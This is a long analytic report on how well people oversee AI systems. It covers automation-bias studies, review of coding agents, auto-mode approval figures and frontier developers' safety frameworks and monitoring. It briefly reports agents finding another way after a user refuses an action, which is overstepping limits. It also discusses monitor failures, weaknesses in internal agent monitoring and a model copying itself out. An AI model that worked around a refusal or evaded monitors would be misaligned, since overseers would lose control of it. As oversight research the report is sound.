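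That calculation assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes, but they probably won't if they rely on the same misleading information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Because the sources agreed, nothing prompted a second look, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

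### What people do with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least AI background changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. These percentages measure people's reliance on AI rather than their mistakes, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

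Kahn and colleagues later ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, this time counting mistakes. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched from a right answer to a wrong one 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those figures include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets still had an advantage after the analysis adjusted for their better practice scores, which makes training a plausible explanation. But cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the study did not test them in combat.

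The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates how often people refused good advice, because it seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right.

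Medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong so often, so the study is better evidence of how far trust can override expertise than of what happens in clinics.

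Evidence supplied by the system can also mislead a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again with a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept 23 of 25 answers if no citation seemed to support the model, but only 8 of 23 if one did. The difference is too large to dismiss, even with such small numbers.

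Other results are more encouraging. In a randomised trial of software for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's prediction in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the software was wrong only 120 times, and they adopted 12 of those wrong predictions, or about a tenth. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors worse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

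### Whether a person improves on the machine

A reviewer can reject most of a system's bad advice and still make the final result worse by overruling the system when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people, AI and the two together. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

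Two tasks from one of those experiments show why. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. Oversight promises tend to depend on people doing well at tasks where the AI outperforms them, and there will be more of these tasks as AI improves.

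The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. *AutoAnalysis*, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments weren't designed to test that difference, so it may have other causes. Trials with doctors fit the pattern too. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

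These averages show that adding a person to a system does not necessarily make it safer, but they do not settle whether human review is worthwhile. Most of the experiments scored ordinary answers, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they stop one disaster. People may also have to make some decisions for reasons of law or accountability.

Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argued that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore cause harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the results. The later evidence supports Green's doubts about untrained or poorly placed reviewers. It also suggests that the first claim is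 too sweeping, since the cadets did much better than the public and some ways of dividing the work were more effective than others. The second claim is harder to rebut, because an agency that has never measured its reviewers' detection rate has no grounds for feeling secure.

### Supervising an agent

Checking an agent's work is usually harder than checking a single answer, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code was correct. In others, it had either a defect that made the visible checks fail or a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement without failing those checks. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

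The reviewers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Those who fixed a defect spent an average of almost eleven minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed one.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a single correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. If relying on agents weakens people's programming skills, it will also make them worse at supervising agents.

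Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent. In one early task, comparing the cost of annual and daily aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

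### What people approve in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, it published figures to support a new default, auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

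The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The vendor replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with a loss of vigilance.

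The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and real users might do better than its testers did. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer protecting months of work. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the human reviewers or the classifier, and a classifier could reach 89% partly by blocking a lot of harmless work. But human reviewers would have to do far better than they did in this test for approving each command to look like strong protection.

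Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because if nearly all commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which is a more useful comparison. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently do push back when they can read and judge what they are shown. Users begin a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

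As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and interrupting when needed (being "on the loop"). According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passed 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Users may have interrupted more often because they were supervising more closely or because their tasks were harder, and the figures do not measure how many errors they caught.

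Developers' own accounts are similar. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents did not explain the gap, and the survey can't show what did. But it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them careful.

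*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge what would happen.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this with AI-supported screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two groups, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists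 read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

In a trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists spent less time reading scans in the AI group. Finding more slow-growing cancers can raise the share found at screening without helping patients, so the number of cancers that appear between screenings is an important second measure. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was no worse on this measure, and it showed that it was no worse.

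The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so explaining its success requires some inference. It probably succeeded partly because the software and the radiologist answered the same narrow question from the same image. A radiologist could judge a marked area without having to trust the software. The software also assigned a second reader to the scans most likely to need one, a kind of division of labour that did well in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues.

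Alarms were also more likely to be real than in the example of the 100,000 outputs. The trial's figures imply that about eight of every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, and that radiologists found about six of those cancers and raised about fifteen false alarms. Roughly three in ten alarms were therefore real, compared with one in 57 in the example. A false alarm led to more tests, and an extra minute spent on a scan harmed nobody. Cancers that the radiologists missed often came to light later, so the researchers could count them.

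Someone approving an agent's actions has few of these advantages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything, and the command takes effect as soon as the user approves it. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents look for another way to finish the task (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

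Errors can also spread before anyone counts them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an access check, written by the coding agent of a company called Lovable, that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Developers could adopt part of the Swedish arrangement by having software sort an agent's actions and send only the risky ones to a person. Anthropic's auto mode does some of this sorting, but no one has to look at the actions its classifier allows, whereas in Sweden at least one radiologist read every scan. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users will probably review these changes better if they can see what an action would change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons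 of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although this may be because careful people do both.

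## What frontier AI developers promise about human oversight

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that a classifier, instead of the user, handles most command approvals. It did not need anyone's permission to make this change. Most other oversight commitments by frontier developers are also voluntary. They concern three decisions: whether to train or release a model, how to monitor its use inside the company, and whether an agent may take a particular action.

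A company's good promise about one of these decisions is little evidence of how it makes the others. For example, a company can spend weeks deciding whether to release a model while copies of that model are already writing code on its own computers.

### The frameworks and their versions

The three leading American developers each publish a framework for the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Each company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and decides what protection a model needs once it crosses one. The frameworks mostly do not cover everyday failures, such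 as an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

The developers' commitments are loosely worded. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's protocols "aim" to address severe risks. "Sufficiently" works much like "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, because the organisation that wants to use the system also decides how much protection is enough.

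Anyone who relies on one of these promises has to check the version. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and the most important promise in it has changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

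### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

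The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. This exception is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument and repeat it for each new model.

The reports do not accompany every release. If a new public model is "significantly more capable" than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read about its risks.

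OpenAI's procedure is broadly similar. A group of staff advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can review the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a tracked field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

Astra was an early test of the upper level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in this forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in mid-November. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that this model and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed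 run. The institute had switched off the safeguards for the test, and it thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

OpenAI can release a model rated "Critical" once its leaders judge the safeguards good enough, and outsiders don't know what finding would have made them hold Astra back. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

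Google DeepMind's framework is even less clear about who decides. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes some of the April version's changes, including a stricter security level, but calls its new governance section thin. It also finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

Unlike the other two kinds of decision, a release decision can wait. The company sets the schedule, so it can easily meet the time condition, and the public is no less protected if reviewers need another month. The pressure to hurry comes from lost revenue and from rivals, and the frameworks allow a company to give in to it.

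Anthropic must delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
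- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match the competitors' protections, and delay until it can.

Neither covers the case where several companies are close together and one is careless, which seems the most likely situation and probably the most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and it could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

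OpenAI has a comparable clause. According to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI has promised to confirm first that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so lowering its standard without saying so would break that promise.

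### Watching models at work inside the company

Frontier developers are among the heaviest users of their own models, which write code, run experiments and help train their successors. A model that misbehaved during this work could damage the company's security or the next model before any customer saw it.

Anthropic's main promise on human oversight is to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. Its policy describes this as complete, centralised logs of all critical AI development activity. AI would analyse the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and for training that departs from the principles Anthropic has published for its models. The wording does not require a person to read any of the logs.

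It is also unclear how binding the promise is. The policy lists it under "We will", in a column that summarises commitments from other documents. One of those documents is Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's existing protections into two groups. In asynchronous monitoring, software, and sometimes a person, examines a model's actions afterward. Blocking interventions take effect beforehand. They include reviews of new code, classifiers that can stop an action, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments where a model can do little damage. A check an hour later may be enough for harm that staff can undo. Preventing a model from copying itself to an outside computer would require a blocking intervention, because nobody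 could recall the copy.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a GovAI study, found published information on how well this later checking works from only Anthropic and OpenAI, and both sets of figures are limited. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented records of an AI attack, but not how many of these reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard them. For example, if the monitors flagged 90% of the invented records and the filters discarded half of those, only 45% would reach a reviewer, but the company could still truthfully publish the 90% figure. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if the employees noticed only the obvious cases.

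Outside testers have also found problems. A related item in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The two groups found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

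A monitor can also be off. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier meant to catch biological risks never ran on the conversations the company was collecting from about 50,000 contractors. Somebody had used a setting intended for internal tests, which disabled both the blocking and the warning logs. When Anthropic discovered this, it had a model scan the roughly 133 million stored conversations, and people then checked 62 that the model had flagged. None contained help that an attacker could have used. The classifier was meant to catch misuse by people, not to supervise an agent, but the same kind of setting could also disable an agent's monitor.

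Sixty-two out of 133 million conversations is about one in every two million. No company could have had people read the rest. As use grows, software tends to take over the reading and refer a few cases to people. Use is growing. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Whatever that valuation measures, researchers could hardly read more than a small part of what such agents produce.

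Anthropic's wording allows this change because it names AI as the analyst. But if a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either maintain it or report the deviation, generally in the next report. Readers might therefore not learn of a cut in monitoring for up to six months.

Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on human oversight. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a measure of how well people can oversee and interrupt its internal agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the worry behind it: agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to other agents, and AI could begin to make the consequential decisions about research. The company plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety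 practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If the plan goes ahead on those terms, outsiders could discover a disabled monitor without waiting for the company to find it.

### Approving what an agent does

Promises about individual actions appear in product announcements and manuals. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Google made a similar promise for its Gemini agent later that year, giving purchases and messages as examples.

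Google's examples are useful because a user can check whether the agent ever bought something without asking. "Of consequence" is harder to define. Deleting a file may be harmless or may destroy a month's work, and OpenAI's wording leaves that judgment to the product. If the agent never asks for approval, the user cannot tell whether it did nothing important or misjudged what was important.

Claude Code's old default avoided this problem because the agent asked the user about every command and file change. In auto mode, the user authorises a whole task in advance, and the classifier acts as an automatic stop. The change may well have made the product safer, since paid testers refused so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. It also makes the description "users approve Claude's actions" out of date.

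A user who approves a whole task with one instruction now authorises far more work than the same instruction used to cover, and can foresee less of it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, found that the longest Claude Code sessions, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

The Anthropic policy did not prevent the change of default, because it contains no promise that users will approve ordinary actions. *Approval is not oversight*, a commentary on the announcement by the software vendor Unless, argues that the old promise was the wrong one anyway. It recommends a boundary that somebody sets in advance, that the system enforces, and that leaves a record. This is persuasive as long as somebody does set the boundary, but a user who accepts the default settings has mostly left that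 to the vendor.

### Five questions for three promises

The table applies the five questions to one promise of each kind. All three promises come from Anthropic, so the differences between them do not simply reflect differences between companies.

| Question | Release: approval of Risk Reports | Monitoring: "eyes on everything" | Action: Claude Code with manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | No named role, and AI does the analysis | The user, whatever their training |
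| About what? | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the plans that depend on it | All critical AI development activity | One command or file change |
| When? | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of some models | Not stated, though analysing logs usually means afterwards | Before the action |
| With what power to stop it? | Full power, with a duty to use it only in two situations | None in this promise, though other safeguards can block actions | The user can refuse, but the agent may try another way |
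| What would show a breach? | A missing report or approval | A critical activity without a log | A command that ran without approval |

The manual approval mode has the clearest answers, but it performed badly when Anthropic tested it. Clear wording makes it possible to check whether a promise is kept, but it doesn't make the person who has to keep it more attentive.

The approval of Risk Reports has a different weakness. Two senior people have complete power to stop a model, but if they approve a bad assessment in good faith, they have kept the promise. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but its policy limits that review to whether the company followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". At least 200 employees can read each full report, and they are probably the best placed to notice a bad judgment. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously.

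### The release promise and the pace of development

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

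This affects Anthropic's promise to review risks every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubles, six months will bring as much change as a year did before. Anthropic would then have to report every six to twelve weeks to keep the amount of change between reviews the same. Its separate analyses of significantly more capable models fill part of the gap, but the company decides which models qualify.

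The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny puts METR's central figure at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

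Readers cannot check much of this and must rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their AI research, which is plausible. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's own threshold uses the same measure. Under the Anthropic policy, the company has crossed it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition has several parts:

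1. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress.
2. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has sustained in that way over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research.
4. The trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

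Anthropic had adjusted this definition on 8 July. Under the new text, AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, because overall progress would then be steady. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A month later, Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks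 from the July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published both documents on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a draft prospectus, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the amendment with the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the amendment is about the direction of the company's research.

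The difference affects what Anthropic has to do next. Several duties in the policy apply to a "highly capable" *model*, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through its expectations, it may not yet have such a model, and the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report would not yet apply. The duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model the company "will imminently develop". But that duty requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too, which would be hard to find with OpenAI close behind.

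So Anthropic crossed its most serious threshold without having to stop anything. The policy commits it at this point to more work on security, logging, tests of its models' behaviour and public reporting. Anyone going by the 2023 policy would have expected a pause unless adequate protections were ready.

Two weeks later, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem was fixable. "Many" is imprecise, and unnamed sources who agree to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees have seen models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

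OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Both companies kept the decision for themselves, as their frameworks allow. Anthropic's second point is correct, but rather uncomfortable for the company. A model withheld from the public can still help build the next one, and the protection then comes from internal monitoring, where the promises are weakest.

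### What California and the European Union add

Legislators built on earlier voluntary frameworks, according to GovAI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

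The law does not set the standard that a framework must meet, but it does hold a company to what it promises. A company that promises only to consider pausing has to consider it but does not have to pause, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer that wording to a promise to pause. The fine is small for companies of this size, so publicity and the ban on misleading statements probably have a greater effect.

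A company's best-known policy may also not be the one the law enforces. The Anthropic policy leaves the requirements of SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices meet the California law and the European code. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as also including practices beyond current legal requirements. Anyone relying on a promise in the better-known text should check that it also appears in the compliance document. If it does not, the ban on misleading statements may still help, but it would be much harder to claim that the company failed to follow its legal framework.

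The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under its safety chapter, a developer of the most capable models must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It must assess the risk of losing human control, among others, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

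The code is stricter than SB 53 about releases because it ties the decision to a limit set before the results come in. Developers still propose the limit, but a regulator can now challenge it. The full model reports go to the AI Office, so the public sees less than the regulator does. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a person to approve an agent's individual actions. The AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, Article 14, but it applies to high-risk systems rather than to frontier models as such.

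### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree to the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) says it is also meant to keep AI working for humanity's benefit.

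Burnham's sentence contains two words that American weapons policy avoids, "control" and "always". The United States preferred "judgment" to "control", and Senator Rosen could not get Defense Secretary Hegseth to accept "always" in April. But the sentence does not specify which humans would have control, which decisions they would control, or when they would act, so a company might claim to comply because its chief executive could shut down its data centres.

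The principle may also be impossible to fulfil. According to Faisal, the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham the day before that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. If the institute is right, a government can require developers to build and test ways of intervening, but declaring the principle does not guarantee control.

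Independent checks would add the most to what companies already promise. Under SB 53 a developer largely describes its own conduct, and METR needed Anthropic's invitation for access. A compact that gave checkers a right of access and let them publish their findings would make breaches far easier to discover. The compact is still a proposal without an agreed text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated domestic law, so British developers and users may wait some time for either.

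### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic defends its looser release promise mainly on competitive grounds. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful company would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

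The argument is a good reason to make a promise conditional, as in "we will pause if our rivals do", but a poor reason to leave the condition vague. Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies and will have to use its best judgment. It could still have specified what evidence would count and let the trust or an outside body judge that evidence. The argument also has little force outside release decisions. For example, a rival's carelessness doesn't justify publishing less about how many planted attacks reach a human reviewer.

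A second defence is that detailed rules go out of date. Anthropic (2026) reports that in its first year under the policy it replaced placeholder tests specified in the policy with ones it thought better, and finished one set of evaluations three days late. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the company could identify and report it only because the rule specified a number of months, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done.

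Flexible tests also depend more on the judgment of whoever interprets them, so it matters more that someone without a stake in the answer does some of the judging. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR thought the report that followed six months later had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's current policy guarantees an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust requests a review.

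Anthropic's test of manual approval for agents supports the developers' case. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on Anthropic's study, quotes the company's view that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

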